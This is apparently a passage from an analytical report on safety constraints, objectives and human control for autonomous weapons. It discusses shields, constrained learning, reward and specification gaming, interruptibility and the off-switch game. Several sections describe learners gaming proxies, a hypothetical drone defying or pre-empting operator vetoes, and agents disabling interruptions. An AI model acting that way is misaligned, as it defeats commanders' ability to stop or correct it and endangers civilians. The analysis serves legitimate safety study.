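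Engineers build the shield before training begins:

1. They write the safety rule in a formal language that a computer can check.
2. They write a rough model of everything the environment might do, such as the range of possible inflows.
3. An algorithm treats these as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. It finds the situations from which the controller can avoid breaking the rule for ever.
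4. In each situation, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another of those safe situations.

The finished shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres. It therefore acts well before anything has gone wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before the edge.

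A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, or it can replace the learner's choice when that choice is unsafe. The second kind also works with a policy that has finished training, and *Follow the STARs* (2025) defines shields this way, as programs that treat the policy as a black box. But a policy that trains with such a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on permanently.

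The guarantee holds only if the model is right. If the real inflow could reach four litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 12 more and flood the room. Some newer shields don't need a hand-written model. *ProSh*, for example, uses a risk budget and a learned estimate of the cost, so its protection depends on that estimate.

For an autonomous weapon, a shield works well for rules that software can check directly, such as holding fire outside a certain area, after a certain time or without an operator's approval. But it can enforce a rule like "never attack a civilian" only for people the software has already recognised as civilians.

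### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed something similar for weapons well before Alshiekh's team put shields on learning systems. In 2009, with US Army funding, he and two colleagues built a prototype "ethical governor" that sits between the program that proposes attacks and the controls that carry them out. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe bounds.

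When the program proposes an attack, the governor converts sensor data, maps and orders into statements such as "target identified" and "target near a cultural landmark". It compares these with a list of prohibitions, some from the law of war and some from the orders for the mission. Changing the law-of-war prohibitions requires special "two-key" permission. If the attack breaks no prohibition, the governor checks whether the orders require it. The default is to hold fire, and the governor allows only attacks that pass both checks.

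The governor then searches for the way of attacking that causes the least "carnage", which it estimates from damage to buildings and from casualties among civilians, combatants and friendly forces. Counting dead combatants as harm is the opposite of rewarding kills, but the governor does this only after its orders have already required an attack. A table sets how much collateral damage is acceptable for targets of five levels of importance. It allows none at the lowest level but even "high" damage at the highest, so the limit does not prevent heavy collateral damage when the target is important enough, and neither does a penalty for each death.

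Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one test the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor allowed an attack that spared both buildings but could have killed the people in the taxi.

The logic worked as intended, but the damage figures were hypothetical, and the team acknowledged the major assumption that the machine could identify targets accurately and report how certain each identification was. In the cemetery test, the governor received correct information that the people were soldiers and the place was a cemetery. Most of the difficulties with distinction arise before the governor receives such information.

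In a later paper, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose simulating many variations of a convoy mission and giving the weapon a readiness score before anyone deploys it. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it barely complies with the law. Letters mark anything beyond that, such as a deliberate effort to reduce civilian harm more than the law requires. The scores would help commanders decide whether to use a weapon, but would not stop it from firing.

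### Three readings of "at most 5 percent"

Designers who have chosen a budget must still decide what it covers. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters, using the example of a planner who may break a limit in at most 5 percent of cases. The planner faces two equally common contexts, A and B, and has three options in each. A risky plan earns a reward of 1.0 and breaks the limit 60 percent of the time. A cautious plan earns 0.8 and breaks the limit 10 percent of the time in B but never in A. Deferring the decision earns 0.3 and never breaks the limit.

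| What the 5 percent covers | Choice in A | Choice in B | Average reward | Violations in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no limit) | Risky | Risky | 1.0 | 60% |
| The average of A and B | Cautious | Cautious | 0.80 | 10% |
| Each context | Cautious | Cautious half the time, otherwise defer | 0.675 | 5% |
| Each decision | Cautious | Defer | 0.55 | 0% |

The average hides B's violations because A's clean record offsets them. If A were open desert and B a town, a drone could stay within an average limit on civilian harm while doing all of its harm in the town, and its good record in the desert would not help the people who live there.

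A limit for each context prevents this, but the planner can still choose a risky plan in some of its decisions within a context, like the drone that strikes its depot on one night in four. A planner that maximised its reward would choose the risky plan in one out of 12 decisions in context A, which would use up the 5 percent allowed there and raise the average reward from 0.675 to about 0.683. A limit on each decision prevents these occasional risky choices, because it excludes any plan that is too dangerous in the situation where the planner would use it.

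*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) notes that when researchers add up violations over a whole training run, an episode that exceeds the limit can be offset by one that stays well below it. A limit on deaths should not allow this offsetting, though it may be acceptable for a limit on a factory's electricity bill.

The stricter readings are also harder to learn. Bagci and colleagues calculate that a learner needs at least 59 trials without a violation to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a plan violates no more than 5 percent of the time. A learner that backs away after every early violation may never complete that many. It then defers in both contexts, earns 0.3 and has a perfect safety record, even though context A had a better plan that was also safe.

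### The test on simulated air strikes

Bagci's team then tested real learning methods in *Command: Modern Operations*, a commercial wargame. The software planned strikes by crewed aircraft, so it was a tool for human planners, not an autonomous weapon. For each mission, it picked one of 8,640 complete plans, 2,304 of which meant standing down. A mission counted as a violation if a crewed aircraft was lost, entered closed airspace or came back with less than 15 percent of its fuel.

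The researchers trained seven learners on 8,000 missions each, spread over five scenarios, and repeated the training with three random seeds. They tested every trained policy on 200 new versions of each scenario, for a total of 3,000 test missions per learner. They ran this test twice, once with each policy's most probable plan and once with plans sampled according to the policy's probabilities. A planning tool might offer such sampled plans as alternatives to its first recommendation.

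| Learner | Reward | Violations, top plan | Violations, random draws | Worst scenario, top plan | Deferred, top plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.686 | 44.2% | 42.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Lagrangian | 0.581 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 27% |
| Lagrangian with blocked routes | 0.570 | 6.8% | 7.9% | 76.5% | 20% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0.497 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 17.0% | 55% |
| Certified set | 0.574 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 26% |

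The table's rewards are for the top plan. The "worst scenario" figure is the highest rate for any one trained policy in any one scenario. A mission counts as deferred if the aircraft never committed to the attack. The table omits two learners. One earned about as much reward as constrained policy optimization and had fewer violations, and the other failed to learn.

The unconstrained learner broke a limit in 1,325 of its 3,000 missions with the top plan, including 1,000 in which aircraft entered closed airspace. Its designers had left closed airspace out of the reward, and the forbidden routes scored slightly higher than the permitted ones the learner found. This failure is simpler than reward hacking because the learner did not need to discover a trick.

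One Lagrangian learner had a block, much like a shield, on strike routes that crossed closed airspace. None of its 6,000 test missions entered that airspace, because software can check a planned route against a map. The block did not protect aircraft from being shot down, and this learner lost more aircraft than the plain Lagrangian learner.

Two policies behaved as the example with contexts A and B predicts. One, trained with constrained policy optimization, violated a limit in 3.4 percent of missions overall, within the 5 percent budget, but all the violations occurred in one scenario, where the rate was 17 percent. The other, from the Lagrangian learner with blocked routes, averaged 3.9 percent but reached 19.5 percent in a single scenario. A commander who relied on the average before flying such a scenario would have badly underestimated the risk of a violation.

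### How the certified set works

The "certified set" is the team's own method, and works like a shield with a learned model of risk. Five classifiers, trained on the missions flown so far, each estimate the probability that a plan will break a limit. A plan is in the set if it passes the checks that software can make in advance and the highest of the five estimates is 5 percent or less. Standing down is always in the set. The policy gives every plan outside the set a probability of exactly zero.

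A learner that tried only certified plans would never find out where the real danger begins. The method therefore lets it try others, but only while violations in that scenario are below about 5 percent of the missions flown. The method checks the classifiers against the results of the last 2,000 training missions. In one scenario, 5.3 percent of these missions broke a limit, so the method lowered the maximum permitted risk estimate from 5 percent to 1.3 percent. "Certified" is therefore too strong a word for a screen that rests on estimates, and Bagci and colleagues say that it is not a formal guarantee.

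The certified-set learner broke a limit in 16 of 3,000 test missions with its top plan and 19 of 3,000 with random draws, and its measured violation rate never exceeded 3 percent in any scenario. It also broke a limit in only about 4 percent of its training missions, compared with 35 to 54 percent for the unconstrained learner. The plain Lagrangian learner did just as well on the top plan, with 12 violations. The certified set's advantage was in training and in the random draws, where the Lagrangian learner had 174 violations.

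The certified-set learner earned 0.112 less reward than the unconstrained learner, almost entirely because it deferred. In the 10 of 15 combinations of scenario and seed where its plan achieved anything, it earned 0.690, compared with 0.692 for the unconstrained learner. The loss came mainly from two scenarios in which the certified-set learner usually stood down. The unconstrained learner found safe and effective plans in both, but in one of them it did so only after a period when about two thirds of its training missions broke a limit. In that scenario, with two of the seeds, the certified-set learner tried an attack only 58 and 64 times during exploration. Nearly all of those missions broke a limit, and it stopped attacking before it reached the good plan.

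The strict limit on violations makes sense for a robot that learns in a factory, where each mistake can hurt somebody, but less so in a wargame, where a violation wastes a few seconds of computing. Designers train a weapon's policy before deploying the weapon, so they could allow many more mistakes in simulation and apply the strict limit only to the finished policy. The team suggests directing exploration towards plans whose risk is still uncertain.

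The method also certified one plan that was perfectly safe but destroyed nothing. The certificate covers only risk, so it doesn't show that a plan is effective.

These results come from one simulator and three training runs per learner, and several learners were still improving when training stopped. A larger gap, for a weapon that must spare civilians, is that neither the reward nor the limits include them. The share of the target value destroyed makes up 40 percent of the reward, and the survival of the attacker's own aircraft another 35 percent. A plan to destroy a bunker would get the same score whether the bunker stood alone or next to a school. The unconstrained learner flew through closed airspace when its reward left out the closures, and even the most careful learner in this study can be expected to disregard civilians in the same way.

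### The robot that covered the dirt

A constraint protecting civilians would fill that gap only if it covered the right things. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) reports a small experiment from October 2026 that shows both how well this can work and how much the designer has to know. The experiment simulates a room of 25 squares, four of them dirty. A cleaning robot can carry dirt to a bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. Its reward is a cheap sensor's count of the squares that don't look dirty.

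After 500 rounds of training on the sensor's count, the robot had covered two patches of dirt and delivered no loads. Osei then trained a second robot with a 2-point penalty for covering dirt or for ending the round with an undelivered load. Covering a patch still gained one point from the sensor, so the robot now lost one point overall by doing it. After 800 rounds, the second robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads.

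The cost had an unusual property. In this room, any dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is either delivered, covered or still in the robot's hands at the end. Over a whole round, therefore,

sensor's gain = loads delivered + cost

The cost equals the amount by which the sensor's gain exceeds the number of loads delivered. If a constraint kept the cost at or below K, deliveries could never fall more than K short of the sensor's gain. The first robot had a gain of 2, with no deliveries and a cost of 2. The second had a gain of 3, with 2 deliveries and a cost of 1. That cost means the second robot was still holding a load when the round ended, although Osei describes its policy as free of such abandonment.

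The comparison is confounded because Osei trained the second robot for longer and also showed it examples of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, the program overwrote those examples during training and the robot's real performance fell back towards that of the first, so the examples seem to have mattered a great deal. Osei also used a fixed penalty rather than a true constraint, and tested it in only one room layout.

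The main limitation in applying this method to weapons is that Osei designed the room and knew every way to cheat in it before writing the cost function. The designers who trained agents to play StarCraft II did not know every loophole beforehand, and after they closed one, the agents found another. Nobody can list in advance every way a system rewarded for destroying targets might harm civilians or record a success that achieved nothing.

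### A constraint is only as good as its measurement

In the wargame, the constrained quantities were easy to measure. The simulator records how many aircraft return, and a real air force does too. Armed forces have no comparable count of the civilians they kill, so a constraint on civilian deaths would have to use an estimate.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small example of how a wrong estimate can make a constraint ineffective. A learner chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a harmful one that earns 1 point and always causes one unit of harm. The limit on harm is zero. But the learner relies on a model to predict harm, and the model's training data contained no examples of harm, so it predicts zero harm for both actions. The learner picks the harmful one. When real results reveal the violation, the training program raises the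 penalty λ, but the learner still picks the harmful action because it scores 1 − λ × 0 = 1, however large λ becomes.

Rare harms are the most likely to be missing from a model's training data. If one strike in 1,000 kills a child who runs into the street, there is about a 60 percent chance that a training set of 500 strikes includes no such death.

Even when the data do include the harm, learners tend to underestimate it. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains that a learner that has exceeded its budget looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost, and the lowest estimate is often one that is too low by chance. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four, so on average the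 learner expects a cost of 9. When the researchers compared estimated with actual costs over 1,000 episodes, both constrained policy optimization and a Lagrangian method consistently estimated too low. Their remedy is to remember dangerous situations and add a cost to similar ones, which considerably reduced violations.

People can also introduce errors when they teach software the cost, for example when officers compare pairs of simulated strikes and say which is worse. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) found that the usual way of learning from such comparisons gets the order right but underestimates the worst cases. Suppose nine strikes each have a cost of 1 and a tenth has a cost of 100. The true average is 10.9. Software that has learned only that the tenth is worse might give it a cost of 5, for an average of 1.4, and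 the strikes would wrongly appear to meet a limit of 3. Li and colleagues reduce the error by pushing the estimates for unsafe cases well above the limit, so that they can't cluster just over it.

Measurement errors can also make a system too cautious. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tests a planner that has to reach a goal without entering a forbidden zone. The planner always arrived safely when it used exact distances or distances from a well-trained model. When the researchers added random noise to the distances, it stopped short of the goal because it detected danger that wasn't there. When the distances were exact but its estimate of its own speed was wrong, it reached the goal but broke a limit in three of five runs.

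Finally, a measured cost is a proxy, and a system can learn to exploit it just as it can exploit a reward. A limit on *visible* dirt would not have stopped Osei's first robot, because hiding dirt under a rug would satisfy it. If a drone's own camera counts the civilians it has killed, a policy that leaves before the smoke clears will record fewer deaths than one that stays to look, so the constraint would favour leaving early.

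The commander who sent a drone to the depot with a limit of three deaths also set limits on area and time. The drone needs only its position and a clock to respect those, but to respect the limit on deaths it has to know who is inside a building it can't see into. Its designers could make it assume the largest number of people who could plausibly be there instead of the most likely number. If ten people could be in the depot, the drone would hold fire, even on the many nights when the depot was empty.

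## Giving value to holding fire

A drone that must assume ten people are inside a depot could circle for an hour to see who comes out, instead of bombing it or flying home. Waiting to learn more is one kind of restraint. Others are accepting an order to stop and using less force than the law allows, for example by stopping a lorry without killing its driver.

An objective can encourage one of these without the others. A system that waits to check every identification may still kill a man it could have captured, and a system that obeys every order to stop may fire far too early if nobody orders it to stop.

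### What waiting is worth

Suppose a drone's software estimates a 70 percent probability that a man under some trees is a lawful target, and the estimate is well calibrated. If the drone waits a minute, there is an 80 percent chance that he will step into the open, where the camera will show for certain whether he is one, and a 20 percent chance that he will get away first.

| Choice | Counting lawful kills | With a penalty of 10 per civilian |
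|---|---|---|
| Fire now | 0.70 | 0.70 − 3.00 = −2.30 |
| Wait, then fire only if he is a lawful target | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Stand down | 0 | 0 |

A system scored only on lawful kills does best by firing at once. Waiting lowers its expected score by 0.14 points because the man may escape, and finding out that he is a civilian adds nothing to the score. With a penalty for killing civilians, the system waits. The penalty doesn't have to be large, since anything above about half a point per civilian would make waiting the better choice here.

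More generally, let p be the probability that the man is a lawful target, e the chance that he escapes during the wait, and c the penalty for killing a civilian. If waiting settles the question, firing at once scores higher only when

p > c/(c + e)

With a penalty of 10 and a 20 percent chance of escape, the system needs 98 percent confidence to fire immediately. Without the option to wait, it needed only 91 percent, because firing only had to score better than doing nothing. If the man is certain to escape, the threshold falls back to 91 percent.

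Waiting has value only if the new information could change the decision. Suppose the second look is right 80 percent of the time instead of always. Even if it indicates a lawful target, the probability that the target is lawful rises only from 70 to 90 percent, just short of the 91 percent required to fire, so the look is worth nothing and the system should stand down. If the look is right 95 percent of the time, the same result raises the probability to 98 percent, and waiting is worth about 0.41 points.

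The discount on later rewards can undo some of this. A discount factor of 0.99 per second cuts the value of a success one minute away to 55 percent. In the example, that lowers the threshold for firing at once from 98 to about 95 percent. The designers may have chosen the factor only to make training stable.

### Does the law require capture?

Lawyers disagree about whether attackers may kill an enemy soldier who is neither surrendering nor disabled by wounds but whom they could easily capture.

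Part IX of the ICRC's 2009 *Interpretive Guidance* on civilians who take part in hostilities limits force against lawful targets to what is "actually necessary" for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. One example is an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who phones targeting information to an attacking air force. He has probably lost his protection from attack, but if the other side firmly controls the area, its forces may be able to arrest him without extra risk to anyone.

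The guidance does not require forces to capture an enemy in all circumstances, or to take additional risks to do so. The ICRC expects the limit to make little difference in large battles and more where one side controls the territory. It cites an Israeli Supreme Court ruling that soldiers may not attack a civilian taking part in hostilities if they can use less harmful means, though the court added that arrest is sometimes impossible or too dangerous.

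In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, Goodman (2013) reached a similar conclusion from a different legal basis, the ban on unnecessary suffering in Article 35 of Additional Protocol I. He argues that attackers should capture rather than wound, and wound rather than kill, when killing is manifestly unnecessary and the less harmful option does not endanger the attackers. In one of his examples, special forces find an enemy commander in the shower with his back to them and shoot him in the head. In another, soldiers who are in no hurry drop grenades on a fighter trapped at the bottom of a well.

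Schmitt rejects the duty, arguing that existing rules already take military necessity into account and that no state practice supports making it an additional requirement before each attack. In his view, the legal question is whether the enemy has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, not whether capture is feasible. W. Hays Parks, a longtime US military lawyer, made a more practical objection, which Sean Watts describes in the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities*. Parks drew on his knowledge of ballistics to argue that bullets often fail to stop a man, so soldiers usually need overwhelming force, and that pausing to consider using less could get them killed.

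Most scholars seem to reject a duty to capture. Reeves and Thurnher (2013), who reject it themselves, describe this as the prevailing view, and Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013), in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, hold that the law permits lethal force as a first resort against identified enemy fighters. Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013) also disputes Goodman's evidence. It argues that one writer he quotes was discussing weapons that make a wounded man's later death inevitable, not the choice between killing and capture.

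But the two sides nearly agree in the clearest cases. According to the ICRC, none of the experts it consulted claimed that attackers must accept more risk to spare a lawful target, or that they may kill him when there is clearly no military need. Schmitt (2013), in *Wound, capture, or kill*, would also protect fighters whom the enemy has "effectively captured", which he says would often give the same result as Goodman's rule. Either approach would probably protect the man in another of Goodman's examples, who is disarmed and surrounded by soldiers pointing rifles at him but refuses to surrender.

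If Goodman is right, designers need a constraint against killing when a less harmful action would work equally well at no greater risk. They could write it as a tie-break. If several actions achieve the mission effect equally well, the system takes the one that does the least harm to people, including enemy soldiers. An objective that counted kills would instead favor the action that kills the most people. If Schmitt and Parks are right, the law neither requires nor forbids the tie-break. Since it gives up no mission effect, an army could adopt it before the legal dispute is settled.

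A military can adopt a stricter policy than the tie-break. Suppose one way of stopping an ammunition lorry works 95 percent of the time and always kills the driver, while another works 90 percent of the time and leaves him unhurt. The tie-break applies only to equally effective options, so the system would choose the lethal one. If the objective instead gives one point for a stopped lorry and subtracts 0.1 for the driver's death, the lethal option scores 0.85 and the other scores 0.90. The designers would also have to subtract something for wounds, or they would recreate the incentive that led Schuller's imaginary robot to maim people. Commanders should decide whether sparing the driver is worth a drop of five percentage points in reliability. Schmitt himself notes that in counter-insurgency, rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force, are often stricter than the law. Ukraine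 already awards ten times as many points for a prisoner as for a kill.

When only a drone is at risk, Parks's warning about hesitation has less force, and Goodman's condition that capture must not endanger the attackers is easier to meet. But a drone built to explode on impact cannot arrest anyone. For the man in the restaurant, the important choice is whether to send a drone or the police, and people make it before launch. The drone's objective can help only if reporting his position and leaving can score as high as striking him.

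### Scoring a vetoed target

Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone gained three points, before any penalty, by defying vetoes on three of its ten missile sites. If the designers give a vetoed site no value, the drone earns seven points whether it obeys or defies those vetoes. If the operator vetoes v sites, it earns 10 − v either way, so it gains nothing by defying her.

This removes the gain from ignoring a veto, but the drone can still gain by cutting the link before the operator issues one. The designers can prevent that by giving points only for sites she has approved. But the drone still scores more when she approves more sites, so if it also selects the images she sees, a policy that leaves out an ambulance parked beside a launcher will outscore one that shows it.

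Another approach is to give the drone points for each veto. Suppose an attack succeeds eight times in ten, so that approval is worth 0.8 points on average. If a veto also earned 0.8, the drone would gain nothing by hiding the ambulance. But for a harder target, where an attack succeeds only six times in ten, a veto would be worth more than approval, and the drone could raise its score by proposing attacks that the operator was bound to refuse. The points for a veto therefore have to match the value of the attack exactly. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar limit in earlier work by Nate Soares and others, which could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

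A shield that blocks every unapproved strike is still worth having, but the scoring also matters, because training that rewards unapproved strikes pushes the policy toward exploiting any flaw in the shield.

### Learning from interruptions

Even with a good score, a system may learn the wrong lesson from people who stop it during training. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wants the boxes from outside more. A drone whose trainers often interrupted long approaches might similarly learn to fire early, before anyone could stop it.

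Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if it learns the behavior that would be best if it were never interrupted again. Their method treats an interruption as temporarily replacing the robot's policy, not as an event in its surroundings. Under certain conditions, Q-learning then needs no further change, because a forced action does not affect its estimate of the best one. With SARSA, each shutdown lowers the value the robot assigns to going out, but a simple change to SARSA fixes this.

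The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite world in which the learner can get from any situation to any other and tries every action infinitely often. A simulator that restarts after each mission can come close to this, but a war cannot, because deaths cannot be undone. The interruptions must also fail some of the time at first and become fully reliable only in the limit. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that the method works only if a parameter changes slowly enough. The result also assumes that the designers have chosen the right reward, so it would preserve a kill count just as it would preserve a better objective.

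The type of interruption matters too. One of the small test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) has a square with a 50 percent chance of halting the agent and a button that disables the interruption. The agent gets the highest reward by pressing the button, but a safely interruptible agent would leave it alone. The paper notes that Q-learning's advantage depends on people overriding the agent's action instead of holding the agent in place. It also lists policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification.

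### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility keeps a learner from taking interruptions into account. Hadfield-Menell's team instead asked when a robot that understands its off switch would have a reason to leave it working.

"The Off-Switch Game" describes a robot that can act at once, propose the action and wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility, meaning how good the outcome is for her, but is uncertain what that utility is. Suppose it estimates that a strike has a 60 percent chance of being worth 4 to the commander and a 40 percent chance of being worth −5. Acting at once is worth 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a commander who knows what she wants will allow only the good strike, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average.

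Her decision is therefore useful information, like the second look at the man under the trees. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human the robot never does worse by waiting, and that it does strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad. They write the gain as

Δ = E[value if the human decides] − max(E[value of acting], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's uncertainty. In the example, Δ is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.

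The gain from waiting shrinks if the commander makes mistakes. If the commander decides wrongly 30 percent of the time, waiting is worth 0.7 × 2.4 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.08, which is still more than acting alone. But if the robot is 95 percent sure that the strike is worth 4, it has a reason to bypass any commander who errs more than about 6 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell's team accept this in principle. Their example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

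This is a serious weakness in a weapon, because a classifier can report 95 percent confidence when it is right 28 percent of the time, and the robot would be hardest to stop when its confidence was most misplaced. Making the robot very uncertain about everything is not a good solution either. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, in which a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use.

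Other assumptions have also drawn criticism. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the robot must already be trying to maximise the human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. The result also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking and that the human is its only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats a warning from the original paper that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

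*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only her AI assistant knows which of them its code suits. Running the right code scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Code for the old system fails on the new one, which scores −1, and code for the new system crashes the old one, which scores −5. If the assistant always asks first, they can average at most 1. If it runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about the riskier new code, they average 1.75. So the best plan for both of them has the assistant sometimes act without asking her, even though they share a goal and she is perfectly rational.

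Similarly, a drone can see who is near the bridge, while its commander knows whether the army still means to cross it. Garber and colleagues found cases in which telling the human more, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, leads the machine to defer less. If the drone can send the commander everything it observes, she can safely make the whole decision, but a jammed radio link may not carry that much.

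A commander also needs the drone to obey a stop order when its software calculates that she is wrong. Obeying a mistaken order usually means missing a target, whereas wrongly ignoring one may kill people she was trying to protect. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) comes closer to meeting this need by giving safety its own terms in the objective instead of relying on uncertainty. One term penalises any first move that permanently removes future options, such as disabling the switch. Applied literally to a weapon, it would also penalise every lethal strike.

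### Objections to restraint

A system that never fires spares every civilian. On the road where 20 of 1,000 people were lawful targets, it would be right about 980 people, compared with 950 for the classifier that was 95 percent accurate. Learning systems do find this kind of solution. Orseau and Armstrong cite a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. The certified-set learner in Bagci's wargame deferred about a quarter of its missions, including some for which other learners found safe and effective plans.

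In the example with the man under the trees, waiting scores higher than standing down, 0.56 against zero. Standing down wins only when every other option scores below zero, and it should win for the classifier on that road. The objection is stronger against a ministry that judges a system by civilian deaths alone. Recording both the lawful targets a system missed and its wrongful attacks would reveal a system that never acts.

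Enemies can also exploit restraint. If a drone holds fire whenever it expects more than three civilian deaths, an enemy who learns the limit can protect a depot by keeping four civilians in it. Schmitt thinks this kind of legal obstacle is often more effective than a physical one, which an attacker may be able to remove. He adds that the prospect of dead civilians on television would deter countries such as the United States and Britain more than many modern air defences would.

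Schmitt would not count the deaths of civilians who volunteer as shields as civilian harm, because he and many of the ICRC's experts regard them as taking part in hostilities. The ICRC would usually count them when the attack comes from artillery or the air, because their presence does not physically obstruct it. Everyone agreed that people whom fighters force to act as shields keep their protection. A drone should count everybody, because a camera can rarely show whether somebody came willingly, and a drone that left out volunteers would sometimes leave out people who were forced.

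That leaves the enemy with an advantage, but any army that obeys the law has the same problem. A machine makes it worse mainly by applying a fixed number that an enemy can discover by trial and error. The commander can vary the number between missions to make it harder to learn, provided she never sets it above what she judges proportionate. She may also be able to get the same effect as striking the depot by acting elsewhere, for example by blocking the road its lorries use.

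The objection about delay is harder to answer, because people can die while the drone waits. Suppose the man under the trees, if he is a fighter, has a chance h of shooting a friendly soldier during the minute of waiting, and that the soldier's death also subtracts 10 points. Waiting is now worth 0.56 − 7h, compared with −2.3 for firing at once, so firing at once scores higher if h is above about 41 percent. The same calculation applies if the man may be about to shell a village.

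Under the formula, the weapon then fires at someone who has a 30 percent chance of being a civilian. The ICRC's guidance lets attackers take urgency into account, but not necessarily that far. Requiring a minimum confidence, however urgent the threat, would prevent the shot, and sometimes a soldier would die as a result. People should make that choice openly for each kind of mission. A ship's missile defence may have only seconds to respond and few civilians nearby, so it can reasonably use a lower minimum than a drone over a town.

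### Why not reward each decision to hold fire?

A system that earns points for restraint could raise its score by seeking out people to spare. Suppose a drone earns one point for each successful attack on a lawful target and 0.1 for each person it considers attacking and then spares. If it flies over a market and declines to attack 400 shoppers, it earns 40 points, as many as it would for attacking 40 lawful targets. It could also turn towards a farmer, decline to fire, turn away and repeat, earning as much from ten passes as from one successful attack. The StarCraft agents that kept shooting down the same shields collected reward in a very similar way.

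Rewarding the drone only when the person really is protected makes this worse, because the drone then gets the most reward by seeking out civilians to aim at. The people below could not know that it would not fire, and every extra pass is another chance for an error. A reward for each minute of waiting would have a related fault, since the drone would keep collecting it after the camera had shown whether the person was protected.

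Scoring a stand-down at zero and penalizing harm is safer. A drone that spares 400 people in a market then scores the same as one that finds nobody in an empty field, so the objective does not reward visiting the market. If commanders want more caution, they can raise the penalty for killing a civilian. Doubling it from 10 to 20 in the first example would raise the confidence needed to fire at once from 98 to 99 percent, without rewarding the drone for holding fire.

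## Checking and regulating the objective

Two drones can look and behave the same on most missions even if one loses 10 points for killing a civilian and the other loses 20. If the objective is a written rule or formula, an inspector can tell them apart by reading it. If it was a reward in training, she can read the code that calculated the reward and the records of the training runs. Otherwise she has to test the finished weapon and infer the objective from its behaviour.

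A reviewer who has the reward code should still test the weapon, because a policy can learn behavior that can't be seen in the code, such as firing early to avoid being interrupted.

Many tests, however, provide little evidence about a drone's objective. If 95 of 100 test scenes show a tank advancing over open ground, a drone rewarded for destroying tanks will attack in all 95, and so will a drone rewarded for stopping the advance. The two can behave differently only in the other five scenes, where the crew has abandoned the tank or the advance has already halted. The inspector has to work out how a drone with a bad objective would behave differently and build scenes that show the difference.

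She also needs many scenes to rule out rare mistakes. Bagci's team required 59 clean trials for a limit of 5 percent, and the same calculation gives about 3,000 trials for a limit of one in 1,000. The trials have to be independent, so replaying ten scenes 300 times each would not be enough.

### What a legal review covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers usually check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective. The article does not set a procedure for the review, and states do not have to publish their findings.

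Article 36 does not require reviewers to examine a weapon's objective, meaning its target list, formula or reward. Its drafters had little reason to require this in 1977, because lawyers reviewing a weapon such as a rifle can leave the choice of targets to the soldier, who has her own legal duties. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so a review of only its warhead and accuracy omits much of what determines whether its attacks will be lawful.

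If a ministry doubles the value that a drone's objective assigns to an infantryman, the hardware and most of the software stay the same, but the drone will fire on less certain identifications and attack people it would not have attacked before. Article 36 does not settle whether changing such a setting makes the drone a new weapon. A careful review would therefore record the settings it covered, as well as the places and kinds of target.

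### Directive 3000.09

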